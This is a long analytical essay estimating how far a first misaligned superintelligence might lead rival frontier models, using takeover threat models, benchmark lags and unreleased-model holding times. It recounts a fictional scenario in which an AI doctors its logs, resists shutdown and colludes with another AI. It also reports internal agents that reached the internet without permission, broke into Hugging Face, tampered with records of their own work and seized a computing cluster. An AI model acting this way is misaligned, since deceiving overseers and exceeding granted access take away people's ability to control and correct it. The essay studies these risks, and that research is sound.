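# How far ahead of other frontier models the first misaligned superintelligence would be

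## What does it mean for one AI system to be ahead of another?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build such models, and they do not all reach the same level of ability at the same time. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that China's top models trail American frontier models by several months or more. For now, a lag like that mostly affects sales, investment and national standing. It could matter much more if a developer built a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

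A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Chess programs have beaten every human for decades, but they are not superintelligent because they can do nothing else. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would not endorse. Such a system need not be malicious. Developers shape a model partly by rewarding behavior they can check, and the model may end up pursuing whatever earned the reward instead of what they had in mind.

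Takeover means that an AI system, or a group of them, gains control of the future against human wishes. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* divides the risk into two parts: the AI is misaligned with humanity, and it is able to overpower humanity. Takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence is a separate danger. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument from power-seeking for why a misaligned system would attempt takeover. Power helps with most goals, so under certain assumptions, which are open to dispute, an advanced system would probably seek it in dangerous ways whatever its goals. If a misaligned superintelligence does attempt takeover, whether it can overpower everyone else depends partly on which other AI systems exist at the time.

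### One system above all others, or several of similar strength

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge contrasts "AI monotheism", in which a single system ends up in control of everything, with "AI polytheism", in which many systems of roughly equal power coexist forever or at least for a long time. Millidge thinks most discussion of advanced AI, at least until recently, assumed AI monotheism.

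*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. People who hold this view generally expect the builders to stay in control of the AI. If the builders lose control, the same reasoning implies that a misaligned system would be too powerful for anyone to stop. By contrast, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that new technologies typically spread through the whole world before a small group can use them to dominate. He concluded that anyone who expects otherwise from AI has to explain why it is unusual.

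The difference matters because the leader may have near-peers, meaning rival AI systems close enough in capability to interfere seriously with its plans. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by Steven Veld for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, explores in some detail what near-peers could do. In the scenario, the leading company has two American rivals only one month behind, and the company's best system, Agent-4, is misaligned and unwilling to accept a shutdown.

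- The US government orders Agent-4 and a rival company's system, Elara-3, to test each other's alignment. In one week they run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-4, however, has doctored its own logs and casts suspicion back on Elara-3, and the human scientists cannot be sure which to believe. The president orders Agent-4 shut down on the balance of probability.
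- Deep-1, the weaker model of a Chinese company, is misaligned too. It studies a stolen copy of Agent-4 and joins forces with it.
- Elara-3 retakes the lead with the help of America's larger stock of chips. Agent-4 and its ally put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 percent, so they bargain. They leave Earth alone and receive three quarters of the rest of the universe.

This is fiction, and Daniel Kokotajlo, Veld's colleague, commented that its events move a bit too fast and turn out a bit too well. It is useful as a list of moves, but not as evidence of their odds. Still, most of these moves plainly require rough parity. A system far below Agent-4 could not have devised the tests or understood the results, and it would have had nothing to bargain with. Joining is the exception, since a weak system with a large stock of chips can be a valuable ally.

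Several strong AI systems would not necessarily be safe, but the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that they would be safer than one. In their example, each new system has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population survives, about a tenth of it will be on humanity's side, and humans may keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do. The example's weakness is that it treats each system's alignment as independent. Frontier developers use similar methods, so if one fails to align its system, the rest may well fail in the same way, leaving humanity with no advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn of long wars between AI systems in which humans are the civilian casualties.

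Having some aligned AI systems around might not be enough to hold a misaligned one in check. Veld argues that aligned systems have two advantages, which are that their claims about themselves are easier to prove because they are true, and that humans will tend to side with them. But a misaligned system has fewer scruples, so it can break laws, act without permission and concentrate on whichever kind of attack is hardest to defend against. Millidge similarly argues that enough aligned systems can contain a rogue one if defense is at least as easy as offense, but that a single rogue system may be able to take over if offense has a large advantage.

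### Three measures of a lead

"Six months ahead" can mean several things, and the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes three of them in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The capability gap is the distance between two systems on some scale of ability at one moment. The calendar lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.

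Measuring how far one AI system is ahead of another requires a scale. For existing models, this could be the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests something like it for regulators. For future models, Gan uses a scale between two milestones from the AI Futures Project. It runs from zero at the Automated Coder, the point at which AI fully automates software engineering, to one at top-expert-dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This range covers much of what writers on AI call takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence. Nobody knows how long takeoff would last. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set many of the terms of this debate, measured it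 from human-level AI onward. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts, he distinguished a fast takeoff of minutes to days, a moderate one of months to years and a slow one of decades to centuries.

The three measures can move in three directions at once. Suppose a leader and a follower six months behind it both agree to stop improving their AI systems, and do so. In Gan's model, their positions then change as follows.

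| Months since the pause began | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 0.058 | 18 months | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 0.058 | 30 months | 5.7 months |

The gap stays the same because neither side advances. The calendar lag still grows by a month every month, as the date when the leader was at the follower's level gets further away. Catching up would initially take twelve months, double the six-month lag, because the follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it draws close. Both sides keep installing chips, however, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that secretly resumed its research after two years would catch up in less than six months. The initial lag and catch-up time are judgments that Gan borrowed from the AI Futures Project,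 not measurements of real countries or companies, and the later catch-up times depend on his assumptions about research.

Suppose both sides race. At full speed, Gan's leader takes 18 months to cross the scale, about 15 for the first half and only 3 for the second. If a follower retraces the leader's path exactly three months later, then by Gan's equations it trails by about 4 percent of the scale three months into takeoff and by half the scale at month 18. For a takeover, this is the more worrying case. Someone who tracked only the three-month lag would think the race was close throughout, even as the follower went from near-peer to much weaker than the leader.

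Strength also depends on more than ability. In a model of competition between two economies, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, track gaps in the quality of each side's technology, how intensively each side deploys it, and how much hardware each side has. A follower with a slightly worse AI model but far more chips can run many more copies, so it may be a more serious rival than comparing the AI models alone would suggest.

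### Decisive strategic advantage and the polarity problem

Bostrom's term for a decisive lead is "decisive strategic advantage", which he introduced in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* and defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination (p. 78, according to Grace's summary of the book). To examine whether a single AI project would get to dictate the future, he asked whether a project would gain such an advantage and whether it would then use it to form a singleton.

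*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. Bostrom already thought that a breakthrough in AI might produce a singleton, because an agency with a decisive lead could use that lead to stop others from catching up.

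Whether an AI system has a decisive strategic advantage depends on its opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. For the same reason, a superintelligence could have a decisive advantage over rivals a year behind it but not over rivals a week behind. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. So even if near-peers could stop a misaligned system from taking control of the world, they might be unable to stop it from doing terrible damage.

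Inferring power from capability is risky for two further reasons. First, Grace pointed out that an AI could be far more capable than the rest of humanity combined and still have no strategic advantage, if its many copies worked for different owners with different aims. Second, power may not stay divided even if rival AIs are roughly equal at the time of an attempted takeover. Bostrom allowed that a singleton might form without a runaway leader, through agreement or a convergence of values. In Veld's scenario, the rival AI systems design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce their bargain, and it comes to run on most of the world's AI chips.

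Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein named the overall question the polarity problem. They call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future, and multipolar if several do so through cooperation or conflict. Contributors to the EA Forum (2021) trace these terms to international relations, where scholars count the centers of power in the world. The polarity problem is to calculate how probable a unipolar outcome is, given that somebody has already built at least one general AI system that plans strategically and seeks power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not estimate whether anyone will build such a system.

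The polarity problem is about the outcome of a struggle, which depends partly on the size of the lead. To estimate that lead for the first misaligned superintelligence, we have to start from today's lag between rival developers, which is the best-documented quantity. Public models show only part of this lag, because developers also have models they have not released. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the particular concern that capabilities could rise quickly inside laboratories while the economy is slow to adopt them, which would leave outsiders with little view of the real frontier.

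A lead also depends on how quickly followers learn what the leader knows. This diffusion happens through publication, staff who change jobs, theft, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A faster takeoff works against diffusion. Millidge argues that a leader pulls away only if its capability doubles in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. If training each successor takes three to six months, as he thought common at the start of 2026, a leader a few months ahead completes one or perhaps two rounds of self-improvement before the others begin theirs.

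The last quantity, how large a gap must be to be decisive, is the hardest to determine. Benchmarks do not measure it, and it depends on how long systems that do not exist yet would take to prepare an attack compared with a defense.

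## How far apart are the best public models of rival developers?

The leading developer's closest rivals are other American companies, whose best public models trail by about three months or less. The best Chinese models trail by somewhere between three and eight months, as do the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Much of that range comes from different ways of measuring the lag.

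### One scale from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored by the share a model gets right. It is difficult to find one that gives useful scores for both OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, and a current model, because tests that were hard in 2023 are often easy today, and models from 2023 would have failed nearly everything on today's hard tests.

The ECI gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Each AI model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is:

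score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores. Two models can be compared "even if they were never evaluated on the same benchmarks" (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*), as long as a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them.

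The numbers are arbitrary, since adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, a score of 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. If that correspondence still holds, a model eight points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

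For example, suppose a leader is at 158, a follower is at 150, and three benchmarks each have a slope of 0.2.

| Benchmark difficulty | Leader's score | Follower's score | Follower's shortfall, as a share of the leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 (easy) | 99% | 95% | 4% |
| 150 (medium) | 83% | 50% | 40% |
| 160 (hard) | 40% | 12% | 70% |

The two models are eight points apart in every row, but they look nearly identical on the easy test, while the leader looks more than three times as good on the hard one. The ECI is meant to estimate the eight-point gap from results like these.

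### From points to months

Two methods are commonly used to turn a score gap into a time lag. One is to look up the date when the frontier passed the follower's score. The other is to divide the gap by the number of points the frontier gains in a year. The two methods can give different answers because progress is uneven. Developers release models every few weeks or months, and some releases improve scores much more than others.

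Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was five months behind the frontier when it came out on April 20, 2026. Epoch AI scores it at 151.6, a level the frontier passed on November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Dividing the gap in scores by the frontier's rate of progress gives a similar lag. The best public model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, and the frontier gained about 13.2 points a year between GPT-5 and April 2026, which gives 5.6 months. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. That raised the estimate based on scores to seven months, although the lag measured by release dates had grown by only three days.

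The discrepancy can be much larger, and it can go the other way. In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2, which scored about 125 in an earlier version of the Epoch AI data. GPT-4o, from the same month, scored 128. At 13.2 points a year, that gap amounts to three months. But DeepSeek-V2's calendar lag, as Gan defines it, was 14 months, because it had only just reached the level of GPT-4. The score gap was small because the frontier had barely moved since GPT-4. The score gap is a better guide to whether a rival could interfere with the leader now.

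The measured lag also depends on how noise in the scores is treated. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by about four months since January, based on work by Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards. For each day from January 1 to May 28, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the frontier was not significantly better. They tested significance by recalculating the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up with an older frontier model if it beat that model in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This rule is generous, since a model can pass it while probably being somewhat worse. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

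### The leading American developers

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, the longest lead on record, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports an analysis by the Epoch AI researcher Jaeho Lee. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has led for about seven weeks.

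Seven weeks is the length of a model's lead. A developer's lead can last longer, because a developer often replaces its own model at the top. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro took first place on March 5, 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro replaced it exactly seven weeks later. OpenAI held first place for almost 14 weeks in total, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Fable 5 has an ECI of 160, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026).

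Going by the same Epoch AI scores and release dates, OpenAI led for 103 days after it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then Google for 23 days, OpenAI for 70, Google for 14, and OpenAI for 96 until Fable 5 was released. OpenAI led for nearly nine tenths of that period, but none of its models kept the lead for much more than three months.

A developer can hold first place for a long time without being far ahead. The next table shows how far behind the frontier each developer's best public model was on May 28, 2026, based on the date when the frontier passed its score.

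| Developer | Best public model | ECI | Frontier passed this score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | March 5, 2026 | 2.8 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | February 19, 2026 | 3.2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | February 5, 2026 | 3.7 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | November 18, 2025 | 6.3 months |

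Even these lags may overstate the differences between the American companies. GPT-5.5 Pro's score falls within the uncertainty ranges for Gemini 3.1 Pro (154.4 to 164.9) and for Anthropic's and Meta's models. The ranking can also change quickly. Anthropic was third among these companies at the end of May and first less than two weeks later.

There is less evidence for late 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different scale, the Progress Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic was the first developer to reach 323 points, in June, and the first to reach 337, on September 1. It also led on December 3, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. A competitor may have led for a while in between. Raschka tracks only the best closed model at each date, so his figures do not show how far behind OpenAI or Google was.

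The trends that scaling01 fitted in July 2026 point to a growing lead for Anthropic on the ECI, with its models gaining 18 points a year against 14 for OpenAI's. But on Artificial Analysis's index, the two companies were on practically the same path and Google was already behind the Chinese developers. Since the ECI had Google in second place less than two months earlier, I would not put much weight on extrapolating either trend. It does seem clear that a small group of companies has been trading places. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as "largely a contest among just three companies", namely Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If this pattern continues, a misaligned system at any one of them would have at least one rival developer within a few months of it.

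### Open-weight and Chinese models

Open-weight models matter here because nobody can withdraw them and anyone with enough chips can run them. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that they had trailed the frontier by an estimated average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely over that period, and it closed completely for a time in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

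The four-month gap that Emberson and Edwards found in May 2026 is only weak evidence of a slight widening, because four months is well within the earlier study's interval. The earlier study also averaged over nearly three years and the later one over five months, and they calculated the averages differently.

The most recent figures are from Raschka. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had been released two days before and was 177 days behind. On the day of release, the lags were 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 days for Ergo.

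A developer's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and grows by a day every day until its next release, so measuring at release understates the typical lag. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, each 64 days behind on arrival, while the frontier advances steadily. Its lag will average about five months. If a misaligned system could choose when to act, it might prefer the end of such a cycle, when the lag is longest.

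China's measured lag is longer. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four months to the 14 it took to match GPT-4. When this analysis came out, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released nine months after o3, had passed it.

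China was seven months behind and open-weight models only three or four, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. This is partly because American open-weight models such as Llama shortened the open-weight lag in earlier years. The rest of the difference probably comes from how the lags were measured. The China study treated two models as equal only if they were within one point of each other, which is much stricter than the 5 percent rule. With a strict rule, the open-weight lag for early 2026 is six months, which removes most of the difference.

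All of these lags are for followers that have access to some of the leader's work. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's "homegrown" capabilities from those it derives from the United States, for example through distillation and smuggled chips. A follower that lost those sources could fall further behind even if its own researchers got no worse.

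### Where the nine-month figure comes from

In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) carried a headline saying that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". The figure comes from The Information's article *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. According to a summary of that article in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), DeepSeek researchers estimated in internal discussions in October that the lag could grow to nine months, from about three to six, if American developers shut off distillation completely.

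The nine-month lag was a conditional forecast rather than a measurement, and it came from people at one of the affected companies. They know their own methods better than outsiders do, but they have never had to work without distillation. Their estimate of the current lag, three to six months, agrees well with the public measurements.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved. Moonshot reportedly expects that the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. A one-year interval would add about three months to its average lag, even if each new model came out as close to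 the frontier as before.

### Why percentage gaps say little about time

Reports on the race between the United States and China often give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, showing that the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the preceding year, 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. On their own, these figures make it look as if China had almost caught up.

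The gap between two models, measured as a percentage of a test score, depends heavily on the test. In the example with three benchmarks above, the follower was 4 percent behind on the easy one and 70 percent behind on the hard one, but it needed the same time to catch up on both. Any fixed test becomes easy as models improve, so the percentage gap shrinks even if the follower stays the same number of months behind.

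Percentage gaps are unreliable on the ECI too, because they depend on where Epoch AI set the scale's zero point. Kimi K2.6 scored 5 percent below GPT-5.5 Pro, but the gap would be 13 percent if Epoch AI had placed the whole scale 100 points lower. Percentages also don't convert to days at a fixed rate. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 8 percent below the leader and 93 days behind, while Ergo was 12 percent below and 177 days behind, so a percentage gap 1.5 times as large came with a lag nearly twice as long.

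### What benchmark scores miss

The ECI handles easy tests better than a simple average does because it also draws on harder ones. However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, notes that the newest benchmarks have few high scores so far. Most results are on the flat lower part of the curve, where large differences in capability produce small differences in score, so the method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. The best models' scores depend most on these benchmarks. The range for GPT-5.5 Pro extends about four points below its score and eight points above it, so the score could understate its capability by more than it overstates it. Errors partly cancel when two models are compared on the same tests. Epoch AI estimates the average gap between open and closed models at eight points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11.

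A bigger worry is that followers tune their models to do well on public tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly for this reason, and warns that its figures may understate the real gap. (It gives a second reason too, which is that the leading companies do not always release their best models.)

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found much the same in 2026, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones and that it did worse in private testing than DeepSeek's own report suggested. As a US agency, CAISI is not a neutral judge, but private tests are the right way to correct for tuning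 to public benchmarks, and eight months is only two more than the strict version of the ECI comparison gives. I think six to eight months is a fairer estimate than four for the leading Chinese models of early 2026.

The results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, are the clearest example of how much the choice of tests matters. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of them, but beat Fable 5, its strongest rival, on only 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to act as an agent, and that none tested serious mathematics or work with very long texts. On FrontierMath, an independent test of very hard mathematics, Kimi K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

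The same analysis measured Kimi K3's lag on two indexes. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives agent tasks and short coding problems 58 percent of the weight, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI. Fitting trendlines instead of using dates raised these lags to 2.9 and 6.1 months, respectively. Defensible estimates for the same model in the same month therefore differ by up to a factor of five.

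This spread suggests that "capability" is more than one thing. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues against placing AI systems and humans on a single scale, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. It extends the index to four separate skills. A follower could then be level with the leader on one skill and a year behind on another, and its average lag would not describe either skill.

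The skill that matters most for takeover is probably AI research, since a developer whose AI is better at research will improve its next system faster. None of the lags above measures this skill directly, and Kimi K3's results show why it would be hard to infer. Kimi K3 was at the frontier, along with Fable 5, in writing optimized code for AI chips, which speeds up experiments, but it was more than half a year behind the frontier in mathematics. If AI research mostly requires skills like writing optimized code, Moonshot was already a near-peer in July. If it mostly requires skills like mathematics, or the ability to choose good experiments, which is harder to test than either, Moonshot was considerably further behind than the usual indexes imply.

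Research speed also depends on how much computation a model needs for each task, which most benchmarks ignore. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 needs more computation than American models do to reason to the same result. Two developers with equal benchmark scores and equal stocks of chips could therefore run very different numbers of AI researchers.

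## How much do unreleased models change the measured gap?

The previous section measured lags between publicly available models. A developer's staff get a new model first, so a takeover could begin with a system that no outsider has used. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. IFP, an American think tank, notes that the models were unreleased and also took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

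If a misaligned superintelligence escaped, its strongest opponents might be other companies' unreleased models. The relevant gap is therefore between the best models each developer has, released or not.

### Correcting the public lag

A developer's holding time is how long it uses a model internally before releasing it. If we know the holding times, we can work out the true lag:

true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

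Suppose a leader starts using a model internally on January 1 and releases it on May 1. A follower starts using an equally capable model internally on July 1 and releases it on August 1. Outsiders see a three-month lag, from May to August. The true lag is six months, from January to July, which is the three-month public lag plus the leader's four months of internal use, minus the follower's one month.

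| | Public lag | Leader's holding time | Follower's holding time | True lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3 months | 4 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| Both hold models equally long | 3 months | 4 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| The apparent follower holds longer | 1 month | 1 month | 4 months | −2 months |
| The leader becomes more secretive | 0 months | 7 months | 1 month | 6 months |

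In the third row, the apparent follower was really two months ahead. The last row is the same race as the first, except that the leader waits seven months before releasing anything. The follower seems to have caught up, but the real gap is unchanged, so a public gap can shrink only because the leader is holding its models back for longer.

The formula corrects the calendar lag, not the capability gap.

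### Documented holding times

Developers rarely publish when they started using a model. Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos Preview in its system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to Anthropic, an early version became available for internal use on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of its alignment. It was the company's first such review before widespread internal use. On April 7, Anthropic gave the model to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

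The public never got Mythos Preview itself, but it did get Claude Fable 5 on June 9. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a general-use version that limits what users can do, released alongside the otherwise identical Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) calls the two "configurations of a new large language model", so Fable 5 was a successor to Mythos Preview rather than a delayed release of it.

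| Model | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining finished, around August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | A precursor existed by November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| o3 | Announced December 20, 2024 | Public release, April 16, 2025 | Almost 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, February 24, 2026 | Release to partners, April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks |
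| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, February 24, 2026 | Public release of its successor, June 9, 2026 | 3.5 months |

The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from *How useful is the information you get*, by Buck of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* supports the GPT-4 figure, reporting that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test the model in August 2022. The dates for o3 come from Epoch AI.

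These intervals start at different stages of development. GPT-4's starts at the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training, when the model still needed months of work. The o1 interval starts with a precursor, Q*, that was probably weaker than the finished model. Both intervals therefore overstate the holding time. The o3 interval probably understates it, because OpenAI must have had the model before announcing it.

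The correction can be large for a single model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3's score nine months after OpenAI released o3. Counting from o3's announcement in December 2024 makes the gap 13 months, minus however long Moonshot had Kimi K2.5 before releasing it. This assumes that o3 was as capable when it was announced as it was on release.

### Who was really ahead in May 2026?

In Epoch AI's scores for May 28, 2026, Anthropic was third among American developers, about three months behind OpenAI. By then Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for three months.

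Anthropic measured Mythos Preview on its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Reading from Anthropic's graph, *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. At the earlier trend of 15.7 points a year, eight points is six months of progress. (The eight months in the title seem to come from Anthropic's fitted trend, which was 4.28 times steeper over the two months after Opus 4.6.)

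Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable to the public ones, but they can be roughly converted. Opus 4.6 had a public score of 155.3, and adding eight points gives about 163 for Mythos Preview. That may be too high, since Fable 5, the newer model, scored 160. Even 160 would have put Mythos Preview level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released two months after Anthropic started using Mythos Preview.

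This shows that the public ranking could easily have been wrong, because the lags between these companies' public models are no longer than the time Anthropic held Mythos Preview. It doesn't show that Anthropic was in the lead. If OpenAI had used GPT-5.5 Pro internally for two months before releasing it, the two companies reached this level at about the same time, and by late May OpenAI may have had something better in house.

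Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This put METR in an unusually good position to compare the companies, but it tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities, partly because its work depends on good relations with them.

### Models known only from what they did

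Other internal models have become known through their results. In October 2026, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. In a note on the paper, Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

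The proof is strong evidence that Anthropic had an unreleased model capable of important original mathematics. To estimate a lag from the proof, we would need to know when Anthropic first had the model and whether a public model could have found the proof with the same effort.

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is even harder to place. Epoch AI lists it as unreleased, with a date of May 8, 2026, but gives it no score because the ECI covers only models with enough public benchmark results.

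Examples like these are also a biased sample. Outsiders hear about an internal model when its developer announces a success or explains an incident, and may never hear about the others.

### Why developers waited longer in 2026

Until 2026, companies seemed to be holding finished models for less and less time before release. Buck argues that competition had pushed them to release models soon after training and testing, and that OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4.

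This changed when Anthropic, fearing misuse, limited Mythos Preview to partners who would use it for defense. Anthropic had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability attackers could also have used. Its scaling policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. According to the review *Claude Mythos* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, was the only earlier model that its developer had at first withheld entirely from the public.

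US government review could delay releases further. An executive order in June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified test for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) explains that developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This could add up to a month to the holding time, or nothing if the government's review runs alongside the company's own tests.

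*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had also recently paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This pause has no announced end date and is separate from the six-week delay in the same essay, which applies to training the next model.

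A developer's own researchers can use a model that it withholds from customers. Anthropic's staff waited a day for Mythos Preview, while the public waited three and a half months for a comparable model. Some newer measures also restrict internal use. Anthropic has delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

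The AI Futures Project suggests allowing companies to do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. It expects this to reverse the usual order and create a "negative internal-public gap", in which models reach the public before their developers use them for research.

### Small among the leaders, larger against everyone else

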